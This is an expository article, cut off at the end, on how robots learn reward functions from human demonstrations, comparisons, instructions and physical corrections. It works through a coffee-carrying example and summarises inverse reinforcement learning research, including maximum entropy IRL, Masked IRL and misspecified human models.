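# Aligning human and robot task representations through learned reward functions

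## Reward functions, task features and how a robot misreads a task

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk, and an open laptop is in the way. The shortest path goes over the keyboard, but the person who asked for the coffee almost certainly prefers a longer path around the laptop, because a spill would ruin it. The request doesn't mention the laptop, and people rarely state such preferences, so the robot has to get this one from another source.

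In reward learning, a robot infers a reward function from what a person shows, corrects, compares or says. A reward function gives each behaviour a number, which is higher when the behaviour is better for the task. The robot then looks for the behaviour with the highest number. Ng and Russell (2000) set out an early form of this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward, and they reversed this by looking for the reward behind given good behaviour. They found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere fits anything a person might do, because it makes every behaviour equally good.

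A robot can also misread a task by measuring the wrong things. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, opens with a similar coffee errand and traces the failure to features, the measurable aspects of a task. People seldom list the features they care about, so the robot's designer or its learning algorithm has to guess them, and a wrong guess leads to wrong behaviour.

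### Scoring a path

The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step. A state describes the world at one moment, including the positions of the arm, the cup and the laptop. An action takes the robot from one state to the next. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. Running it once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

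A feature turns a state into a number, such as how close the cup is to the laptop. Adding up that number over all the states in a trajectory gives the feature's total for the whole run. The simplest reward function multiplies each total by a weight and sums the results:

R(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …

Here τ is the trajectory, Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the feature totals, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights. A positive weight means the person wants more of the feature, and a negative weight means they want less.

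The robot can carry the coffee along two paths. Path A goes over the laptop and has a length of 1.0 and a closeness to the laptop of 0.8. Path B goes around the laptop and has a length of 1.4 and a closeness of 0.1. The person dislikes both length and closeness, with weights of −1 and −2 respectively. The reward is −1 × 1.0 − 2 × 0.8 = −2.6 for path A and −1 × 1.4 − 2 × 0.1 = −1.6 for path B.

| Path | Length | Closeness to laptop | Person's reward | Reward from length alone |
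|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, over the laptop | 1.0 | 0.8 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| B, around it | 1.4 | 0.1 | −1.6 | −1.4 |

The person prefers B by a full point. The last column will matter later.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this linear form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and much later work does too. Their driving simulator shows how much the weights can change a car's behaviour when the features are fixed. It described each moment on a motorway by the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions above all and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five using the same features, but with different weights in the reward. The weight on a collision was about −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for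 the nasty one.

### Why not just copy the person?

A robot can also learn by imitation, which trains a policy directly on the person's actions in each state without modelling why the person chose them. Abbeel and Ng objected that circumstances change. A driver who repeated yesterday's steering on today's motorway would soon hit something, because the traffic is different. They argued for learning the reward instead, because the field of reinforcement learning treats it as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the coffee case, if somebody moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, the old detour may pass right over it, but the two weights still identify the better path.

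Errors also compound when a robot copies demonstrations. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) describes how a copied policy drifts slightly into situations the demonstrations don't cover, chooses worse actions there, and so drifts further.

Abbeel and Ng measured the difference on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried any reward. One learner repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert act, and moved at random elsewhere. Abbeel and Ng's learner inferred a reward over the 64 regions and came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying learner needed. It needed fewer still when they restricted it in advance to the regions that carried reward. So knowing the right features saves the person work, as well as making the result correct.

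A reward function can be hard to write by hand, even for people who can do the task. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed they could write down the weights for driving well.

The drawback of reward learning is that it has to assume something about how people behave. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a survey of over 100 papers, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe a trade-off between imitation and reward learning. Imitation needs no model of the person, but it reproduces the person's mistakes and adapts badly to new conditions. Reward learning can carry over to new situations, but only with such a model and often with a great deal of data.

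### People as noisy choosers

The usual model is that people tend to choose what is better for them, and sometimes slip. Robotics researchers call it the noisily rational model, or the Boltzmann model after the distribution in physics that has the same form. The probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward:

P(choice) = exp(β · R(choice)) / sum of exp(β · R(option)) over all the options

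The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows without limit they always pick the best option.

With only two options the formula depends on nothing but the gap between their rewards:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(B) − R(A))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry formula, after a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons. In the coffee example the gap is 1.0, so the person picks B with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and above 0.99 at β = 5.

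Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for good enough. They assume only that the person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by some fixed amount on average. The distribution that meets this condition without further assumptions is the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, and this is the Boltzmann distribution. Each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. For the two coffee paths, an average shortfall of 0.27 gives β = 1, and a shortfall of 0.5 gives β = 0, which means the person is equally likely to choose either path.

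The robot uses the model and Bayes' rule to infer the person's weights from their choices. For example, it might start with two equally likely guesses about the closeness weight: 0, meaning the person does not care about the laptop, or −2. The length weight is −1 either way and β is 1. The person would choose B with probability 0.40 under the first guess and 0.73 under the second. One choice of B raises the probability of the second guess from 0.50 to 0.65, and three raise it to 0.86.

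The choices don't determine the weight exactly. If length has a weight of −1, path B beats path A whenever the penalty on closeness is larger than about 0.57, so people with penalties of 0.6 and 60 both prefer B. This is a small example of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell encountered. The data also can't separate β from the overall size of the weights, because doubling β and halving every weight leaves every probability unchanged.

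A known flaw of the model is that it treats nearly identical paths as separate options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace this to the model's origin in mathematical psychology, where R. Duncan Luce designed the underlying rule for choices among distinct options, which robot paths often are not. If two equally good paths lead to a goal, one on the left and one on the right, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more paths are added on the right, almost the same as the one already there, the model gives each of the four 0.25. The predicted chance of going left has halved, although the left path hasn't changed.

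They tested this on 80 people recruited online, using pictures of paths around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% chose left. A separate group saw two extra paths on the right, and 41% of them chose left. The Boltzmann model, calibrated on the first group, predicted 23%. Their replacement, LESS, discounts each path according to how many others have similar features, and it predicted 47.5%. Only 37 people's answers went into the second comparison, so the exact size of the error is uncertain. The flaw matters in practice because many possible arm movements are near-copies of one another, and a narrow path between two obstacles has fewer near-copies than a path through open air. The plain Boltzmann model is still used, including in the 2026 work from MIT and New York University.

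### One model for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

A person can teach a robot by moving its arm through the task, by pushing it off course, by choosing between two videos, or by hitting the off switch. Jeon and colleagues treat all these kinds of data as choices under the same Boltzmann formula, and call the general form a reward-rational choice. Applying it means first working out which options the person was choosing from, including the ones nobody listed, and then translating each option into a robot trajectory, since the reward function can only score trajectories.

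| What the person does | What they chose from | The trajectory behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on show | The one they picked |
| Demonstrates the task | Every trajectory they could have shown | The one they showed |
| Pushes the arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching off or doing nothing | The robot stopping there for good, or carrying on |
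| Gives an instruction | Every instruction that would make sense in the setting | Any trajectory that satisfies the words, all equally likely |

Switching a robot off ends one run, but when treated as a choice, it is also evidence that the person would rather have the arm frozen in mid-air than see it finish what it was doing. This is a Bradley-Terry comparison between two trajectories. Treating instructions as choices also helps the robot interpret them. A robot that never moves obeys "keep away from the laptop" perfectly, but somebody who wanted that would have told it to stay put. Because the formula weighs the chosen instruction against the others, it makes it less likely that the person wanted the robot to stay still.

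Different kinds of feedback also carry different amounts of information. A comparison rules out the weights under which the rejected path would have scored higher, which is about half of the possible weights. A demonstration usually rules out more, because the person chose that path over every other one. Jeon and colleagues tested how the two combine in eight small grid worlds, with three colour features and 50 different true rewards. It was better to ask for demonstrations early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and for comparisons later, for fine adjustment. Using both narrowed the reward further than demonstrations alone, and in fewer rounds than comparisons alone.

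The first step is risky because the designer has to assume the option set behind a demonstration or a push, which nobody observes. Someone who guides a heavy arm along a clumsy path may have been unable to manage a smoother one. If the robot's model includes smoother paths among the options, the robot will treat the clumsiness as a preference. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that guessing the options wrong can make the reward estimate worse.

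### When the robot measures the wrong things

Everything so far assumes that the person and the robot judge paths by the same features. If the robot considers only length, with the correct weight of −1, and not closeness to the laptop, it scores path A at −1.0 and path B at −1.4, and carries the coffee over the keyboard. Its planning is correct, because path A is the best path when only length counts.

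Feedback does not correct this robot's error and can make it worse. The person keeps choosing B 73% of the time. The robot's algorithm can adjust only the weight on length, and the value that best fits these choices is +2.5, because 2.5 times B's extra length of 0.4 gives the missing point of reward. The robot now has a reward function that favours long paths, so it will carry the coffee along a needlessly long path even on a desk with no laptop.

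In their 2024 survey, Bobu, Peng and their colleagues explain that a person attends only to the sensory information that matters for the task. They call the result the person's representation. The robot also has a representation, which may be a list of features or something a neural network has learned. People judge behaviour and give feedback using their own representation, but the robot's algorithm interprets the feedback as if it were based on the robot's. A difference between the two is called representation misalignment, and it may lead the robot to learn the wrong reward however carefully the person teaches.

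*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing*, which proposes using people's typed corrections to repair a robot's features, distinguishes three ways a set of features can be wrong. The set can be incomplete, as with the robot that has only length. In *Aligning Robot and Human Representations*, a talk at MIT, Bobu recalled a real assistive robot that moved a cup to within inches of her face. The robot avoided collisions, but that was the closest it came to accounting for personal space.

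The harm from omitting a feature depends on how much it contributes to the reward. Abbeel and Ng proved that when their features cannot express the true reward exactly, their method falls short of the expert by an amount at most proportional to the largest amount of reward the features miss at any state. This guarantee is useful when the missed reward is small. In the coffee example, though, the laptop accounts for 1.6 of the 2.6 points that path A loses.

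A set of features can also include some that do not matter. Suppose the robot also measures distance to a wooden bowl, and the bowl stood next to the laptop in every demonstration. Every detour around the laptop was then also a detour around the bowl. The data do not show which one the person was avoiding, so the algorithm may put some of the weight on the bowl. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that fits the training data but has nothing to do with what the person wants. It has no visible effect until somebody moves the bowl.

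The third fault is that a feature can suit one scene but be too narrow for another. A robot that measures distance to the laptop will protect the laptop. If a phone lies on the desk the next day, the robot may pass right over it, even though the person was worried about spilling coffee on any electronics.

Some disagreements about coffee are only about weights. Bobu and Peng imagine one person who wants the coffee fast whatever the mess and another who wants none of it spilled. The same two features can describe both people, and reward learning was built to learn how each person weights them. They also describe a robot that has the right feature but has learned it badly from too little data. It needs more examples of that feature, and teaching it a new one would be wasted effort. Demonstrations can also leave a feature's weight uncertain. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know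 What to Ask*, look for this uncertainty in how much a feature's value varies across demonstrations. If people care about a feature and show it consistently, its value varies little. If it varies widely, the demonstrations probably don't show how much the feature matters. Their robot names the doubtful features in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than random requests did.

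A low β can be a sign that the robot is missing a feature. In the coffee example, if the weight on length is fixed at −1 and β can vary, the β that best fits a person who mostly picks B is zero, so the person seems to the robot to be choosing at random. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β to detect missing features. In its example, a person keeps pushing a robot's arm down because they want cups to stay near the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. The method estimates β together with the weights, whereas most earlier methods fixed β in advance and found the most likely reward. If β is low for every reward the robot can express, probably none of them explains the person.

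The method cannot fully distinguish a missing feature from a careless person, because both look like noise. Adding features can make this worse, since some wrong combination of them will often fit the few corrections the robot has received. Bobu, Bajcsy and their colleagues expect more numerous and varied corrections to expose the mismatch eventually, because no single reward will explain them all, even if each can be explained separately. However, a person may not want to push a robot that many times while it is carrying a full cup.

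### Four kinds of representation

A list of named features is one of four kinds of robot representation described in a 2024 survey by Bobu and colleagues, who also propose a formula for scoring how closely two representations match. The first kind uses raw observations, such as camera images, directly. This keeps everything the sensors recorded, but the space is so large that good performance across many situations can take thousands of demonstrations per task, and it is hard to see what the system relies on. The second is the feature set, as in the coffee example. It is short and readable and needs little data, provided it contains the right features. The third is the learned embedding, a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from its observations. Engineers can train one without human labels by giving the network a substitute exercise, such as reconstructing an image from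 the list, but the numbers then may not correspond to anything a person cares about. People can bring the embedding closer to their own view by supervising the training directly, but this takes more of their time. The fourth is the graph, which stores objects such as a mug and a table as nodes and relations such as "on top of" as links. Graphs are easy to read, but people have to build and maintain them, and the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of objects. According to the survey, better structure generally brings better alignment, but it always takes effort, whether in collecting data for raw observations, writing down features or relations for sets and graphs, or designing good training exercises for embeddings.

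## Demonstrations: taxi routes and a tabletop arm

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) recovers a reward function from demonstrations. It began with a test of whether a given policy is optimal under a given reward. If the reward depends only on the state, the robot earns the reward for its current state whatever it does next, so the best action is the one that leads, on average, to the most valuable next states. Oh's university lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this test in a few lines. Ng and Russell used it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* to describe every reward function that makes a given policy optimal.

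That set is large, so they also needed a way to pick one reward from it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they looked for a reward under which the demonstrated policy beats every alternative by a margin. This suits a flawless expert, but if a person sometimes takes a bad path, their behavior may not clearly beat the alternatives under any reward, and then the method has no good reward to choose.

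### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng found a way for a robot to do the task well without knowing the true reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected reward depends only on the weights and the policy's expected feature totals. If the robot's totals equal the person's, both earn the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. If the totals are close, the expected rewards are close too.

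Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the reward weights under which the person outscores it by the widest margin. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights. The algorithm adds this policy to a list, looks for weights under which the person outscores every policy on the list, and repeats until no weights give the person more than a small lead. They proved that the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations needed grow only slightly faster than the number of features.

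The method produces a list of policies. In the driving experiments, the researchers picked one by eye. The robot can also draw a policy at random at the start of each run, with the odds set so that its average totals match the person's. The theory allows this, but the behaviour can look strange. If a person always passes the laptop at a closeness of 0.4, a robot that passes at 0 half the time and at 0.8 the other half has the same average, so the matching rule does not favour the steady path over the erratic mixture.

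### The maximum entropy gradient

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with a principle from statistics. Many probability distributions over trajectories match the person's average feature totals. They took the one with the greatest entropy, which is again the noisily rational model, here with β set to 1:

P(τ | θ) = exp(θ·Φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

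Here θ·Φ(τ) is the trajectory's reward, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·Φ) over all trajectories.

Learning means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The logarithm of the probability of one demonstrated trajectory τ* is

log P(τ* | θ) = θ·Φ(τ*) − log Z(θ)

To see how this changes with one weight θₖ, differentiate each term. The first gives Φₖ(τ*), the demonstrated total of feature k. The second gives the sum of Φₖ(τ) · exp(θ·Φ(τ)) / Z(θ) over all trajectories. Since exp(θ·Φ(τ)) / Z(θ) is just P(τ | θ), this sum is the average total that the current reward predicts. Averaging over the demonstrations gives

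gradient for θₖ = demonstrated total of feature k − predicted total of feature k

The two coffee paths, A with a closeness of 0.8 and B with 0.1, illustrate this. If the person takes B 73% of the time, the average demonstrated closeness is 0.29. With the weight on length fixed at −1, the gradient for closeness behaves as follows.

| Weight on closeness | Predicted chance of path B | Predicted closeness | Demonstrated minus predicted |
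|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.23 |
| −1 | 0.57 | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| −2 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.85 | 0.21 | +0.08 |

A robot that starts with a weight of 0 predicts more closeness than the person shows, so it lowers the weight. It stops at −2, where the totals match. If it had started at −3, it would have raised the weight.

If the weight on length can change too, this one scene no longer determines the weights. Any pair that puts B one point ahead of A fits equally well, including the earlier misreading of +2.5 on length and 0 on closeness. The robot needs scenes in which the long path isn't also the safe one.

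The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the predicted totals without listing every path. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, and at each state it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths onward. The ratios between these sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass from the starting state then uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state, which gives the feature totals. When the outcome of every action is certain, the problem has no inferior local maxima, so following the gradient leads to the best fit. When outcomes are random, the algorithm uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

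### Predicting taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues wanted to learn what drivers care about when they choose a route. They collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. Their map of the area around Pittsburgh had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. After fitting the traces to the map, they cut them into about 13,000 trips and dropped roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and kept 7,403 for testing.

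The reward's 22 features counted the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed and with each number of lanes, and the turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. All the drivers shared one set of weights whatever their destination, so the learned weights describe the preferences of the group. To save computation, the model covered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

They gave each model the start and end of a test trip and compared its predicted route with the real one.

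| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The action-based model applies the exponential formula at each intersection, while the maximum entropy model applies it to whole routes. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first street, the action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the way back from B to A, where the branching is different, the same three routes get different probabilities. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third in both directions. It also assigned more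 probability to the routes drivers took, with an average log probability of −6.85 against −7.91. If these are natural logarithms, it gave a typical trip almost three times the probability that the action-based model did.

The improvements were statistically significant, but the lead over the best rival was only about one percentage point of distance. The comparison with the fastest route is more informative about reward learning itself. The 22 learned weights matched about six percentage points more of the distance than travel time alone, but the prediction still matched less than 90% of the distance on nearly half the trips. The features left out some of the reasons for a driver's choice, such as the time of day and the weather. The weights therefore can't represent a preference for avoiding a steep road only in winter. The test also measured only prediction, and a model can predict routes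 well without identifying the drivers' reasons.

### The laptop and the bowl

Taxi drivers' trips cross a whole city and vary a great deal, while a person teaching a robot arm might give five demonstrations on one desk. Suppose a laptop and a wooden bowl both lie on the right, and the person carries the coffee around the left. The left path is longer than the right path (1.4 versus 1.0) but has a lower closeness to each object (0.1 versus 0.8).

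The robot considers three explanations: the person puts a weight of −2 on the laptop, on the bowl, or on neither. Length has a weight of −1 in every case. The probability of going left is 0.73 if the person cares about either the laptop or the bowl, and 0.40 if they care about neither. Using Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its initial belief in each explanation by the corresponding probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The laptop and bowl explanations are always multiplied by the same number, so the robot can't tell which of the two objects the person cares about, however many times they repeat the same detour.

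| What the person wants to avoid | Initial belief | After three detours | After a fourth, with the bowl moved to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| The bowl | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

After three detours, the robot infers that something on the right matters. Once the bowl is on the left, a person who wanted to avoid it would go left only 14% of the time, so a single detour past the bowl is strong evidence that the person is avoiding the laptop.

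Varied scenes still leave some ambiguity because people also divide their attention unevenly. Someone concentrating on keeping the cup upright may carry it past the laptop at varying distances, even though they want the laptop kept dry. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own β, which measures how consistently the person attends to it. Each β appears in the formula only multiplied by its feature's weight, so a laptop weight of −2 with a β of 0 produces the same demonstrations as a weight of 0. The robot has to ask which weight is correct.

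### Masked IRL

Somebody has to think of moving the bowl, and moving it takes effort. The instruction "stay away from the laptop" gives the same information. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combines such instructions with demonstrations. A Franka arm with seven joints hands over a coffee mug in a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. A list of 19 numbers describes each state: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its rotation, and seven for the locations of the person, the laptop and the table.

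The reward is a neural network that takes these raw numbers together with the instruction, so nobody has to write a list of features. One network can represent many preferences because changing the instruction changes how it scores the same state. A pretrained language model first converts the instruction into a numerical code, which the network uses to scale and shift the 19 inputs. Training follows the maximum entropy method. Without a feature list, the network can learn to rely on any of the 19 numbers that happens to vary with the demonstrated behaviour, which is the same problem as with the bowl.

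The mask addresses this. Hwang and colleagues give GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, the instruction and a description of the state, and it marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "stay away from the laptop" the correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and measures how much the reward changes. It then minimises the sum

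total loss = demonstration loss + λ × change in reward under the noise

The demonstration loss is the negative log probability of the demonstrations, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes the network for using irrelevant numbers. Setting those numbers to zero would be simpler, but a single error in the mask would then permanently remove information. With the noise penalty, the network can still use a wrongly masked number if the demonstrations support it strongly enough.

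Instructions can be ambiguous too. "Stay away", for example, doesn't specify what the robot should avoid. Hwang and colleagues give another OpenAI model, GPT-5, the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same endpoints. They ask it for a fuller instruction that explains the difference between the two paths. If the demonstrated path bends away from the table, the model can fill in "from the table". When several readings fit, it returns all of them, and each becomes an extra training example.

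The simulated preferences combined five features: the distances to the table, the person, the laptop and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each feature could count for, against or not at all, giving 242 preferences after excluding the empty one. Training used 40 preferences and fine-tuning used 30 others. The test measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two unseen trajectories. The main baseline, which used the same network and instructions without any mask, needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach comparable performance. Setting irrelevant numbers to zero required up to 33% more demonstrations, and did poorly when the masks came from GPT-4o instead of the true preference.

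The masks contained many errors. With clear instructions, GPT-4o found every relevant number, but only 79% of the numbers it marked as relevant were correct. With ambiguous instructions, only 53% were correct. GPT-5's clarifications raised this to 71%, though GPT-4o then missed slightly more of the relevant numbers. On average, 76% of the clarification attempts included the intended meaning. Each preference involved a single feature, which made this part of the test easier. On preferences it had not trained on, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than the baseline trained on the ambiguous instructions.

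Two experts guided the real arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Hwang and colleagues then used each learned reward to choose the best of a set of recorded trajectories and measured regret, or how far the choice fell short of the truly best one. Masked IRL's regret was 44.8% lower than the baseline's with GPT-4o's masks and 59.4% lower with perfect masks. These are good results on new preferences, though experts demonstrating an assigned preference are probably more consistent than someone demonstrating their own preferences at home. A mask also can't add information missing from the state, so if the state's 19 numbers don't include a phone lying on the desk, the network can't account for it.

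### When the model of the person is wrong

The taxi study and Masked IRL both rely on the noisily rational (Boltzmann) model, but real people are short-sighted and misjudge physics. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various known biases and found that a bias does fairly little harm if the robot knows about it. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model did much more harm than the differences between the biases. In one example, a person looks at most four steps ahead in a grid and walks to a nearby reward at the bottom, unaware of another at the top. If the robot assumes the person saw both rewards, it concludes that the bottom one can't be much smaller than the top one.

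No model of people will ever be perfect, so it matters how much the model's errors affect the learned reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first proved that when actions are continuous, as with a joystick, even a tiny error in the model can be serious. For any set of demonstrations, a person could differ from the robot's model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the robot to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of the exact actions recorded, but not those of very similar actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, which seems fair.

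Their main result is more hopeful. They measure the error of the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the person visits. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity, the expected error in the reward's parameters θ obeys

average of ‖θ_learned − θ_true‖² ≤ (2 / c) · D

where c measures how sharply the log probabilities curve as the parameters change. The assumption roughly means that if raising the reward of chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further won't bring vanilla back. Many natural biases satisfy it, but Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that doesn't. Since the bound is on the squared error, halving the guaranteed distance from the true reward takes a model four times as accurate.

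They tested this in small grid worlds with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played the game, and a policy trained to imitate them stood in for the human. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the robot's model moved from near-perfect play towards this human policy, the error in the inferred reward shrank, and no small modelling error made it very large. The evidence is limited because the only unknown in the game's reward was the horizontal position of the pad, while a household robot could be wrong about many more things.

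Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replied that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. A very small reward and its negative have similar parameters but lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead used a distance that compares how two rewards rank policies, and reached much more pessimistic conclusions. If the robot assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies a reward for each step of delay, the inferred reward could be far from the true one. This is because a learner can add bonuses and penalties that cancel along every path at the assumed discount factor, so no demonstration can rule them out, but they no longer cancel at the person's real factor. A slightly wrong model of how the world responds to actions carries the same risk. An error in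 β does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate study what can go wrong across all possible rewards, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward and that probabilities change smoothly with it. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of allowed rewards may avoid some of these problems. A short list of features is one such restriction, but it helps only if the set still includes the person's true reward.

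In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that people plan all the way to the end of a task. Their method learns one reward together with several policies that look different distances ahead, and mixes them according to the situation. On test episodes with 52 people crossing a simulated road, it predicted the next action correctly 64.7% of the time, against 54.9% for the standard method. With 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Yet the learned reward was consistent with the standard method's. This is mildly reassuring, because a clearly wrong assumption about foresight hurt the predictions more than it changed the reward. However, nobody knows the participants' true rewards, and both estimates could share an error.

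*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator whose behaviour in every environment fits the same reward, one close to the true reward. The learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the demonstrator does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. This result covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal or more random than the robot assumes. It may not cover the short-sighted walker in the grid, whose behaviour would fit a different false reward each time the layout changed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning the task, whereas most earlier work assumed that a person's policy stays fixed.

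Another option is to learn how people's behaviour relates to their goals. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it maps new behaviour directly to a reward. The behaviour can be clumsy, or even a gesture, as long as people behave the same way in training and in use. They prove that, with enough data, the method is as accurate as the behaviour allows. It did nearly as well as possible on an earlier benchmark of biased behaviour, and also worked with poor demonstrations on simulated robot-arm tasks. However, it needs a collection of tasks whose true rewards are already known. A designer could assign those rewards for a cup and a laptop, as Hwang and colleagues did with their experts, but the examples would then show how people act on instructions, which may differ from how they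 act on their own preferences.

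## Physical corrections: pushing an arm that carries a cup

A person who teaches by demonstration has to perform the whole task, including the parts the robot would have got right. Someone standing next to a working arm can instead push it when it goes wrong. Many arms that work near people give way to a push because they use impedance control, which moves the arm as if a spring connected it to its planned path. When the person lets go, the arm returns to that path. If the path carries a mug too high above the table, the person has to hold the arm down until the task is over.

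In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) treated a push as evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong, because people usually push a robot when it is doing something wrong. Their robot updates the reward function's weights during the task and changes how it completes the rest of that task.

### From a push to new weights

Ideally, the robot would keep a probability for every possible set of weights and plan for everything it might learn from later pushes. Existing methods are far too slow to do this on a moving arm, so Bajcsy and colleagues simplified the problem. Their robot keeps only its single best estimate of the weights. It plans as if that estimate were correct, so it never moves just to find out what the person wants. It also interprets each push as a request for a whole new trajectory, which it finds by bending its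 current plan:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

Here ξ_R is the robot's planned trajectory and ξ_H is the one the person presumably wants. U_H contains the force of the push at the moment it happens and zeros at all other times. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly over the neighbouring points of the path, and μ sets how far the path bends. Without this smoothing, a push would move only one point and leave a spike in the path.

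The noisily rational model then links the bent path to the weights θ, with an added penalty for large changes:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The number λ sets how much people dislike the effort of pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues estimate the sum over all possible trajectories with Laplace's method, which uses only the shape of the expression near the robot's current plan. This gives

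P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

They also assume that the true weights are probably close to the current estimate, with a number α setting how close. The most probable new weights are then

θ_new = θ_old + α · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The λ term drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights. A feature's weight goes up if the bent path has more of that feature than the planned path, and down if it has less. This update is the maximum entropy gradient with the robot's current plan in place of the predicted average. Earlier methods had nearly the same rule, derived in other ways, but used it to improve the robot's next attempt.

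In the coffee example, suppose the robot has features for both length and closeness to the laptop but starts with a weight of 0 on closeness. It starts along path A, which goes over the laptop. The person pushes the arm sideways, which increases the path's length from 1.0 to 1.1 and reduces its closeness from 0.8 to 0.5. With α = 1, two such pushes have the following effect.

| | Weight on length | Weight on closeness | Reward of path A | Reward of path B |
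|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −1.0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.40 |
| After one push | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.14 | −1.29 |
| After two pushes | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.28 | −1.18 |

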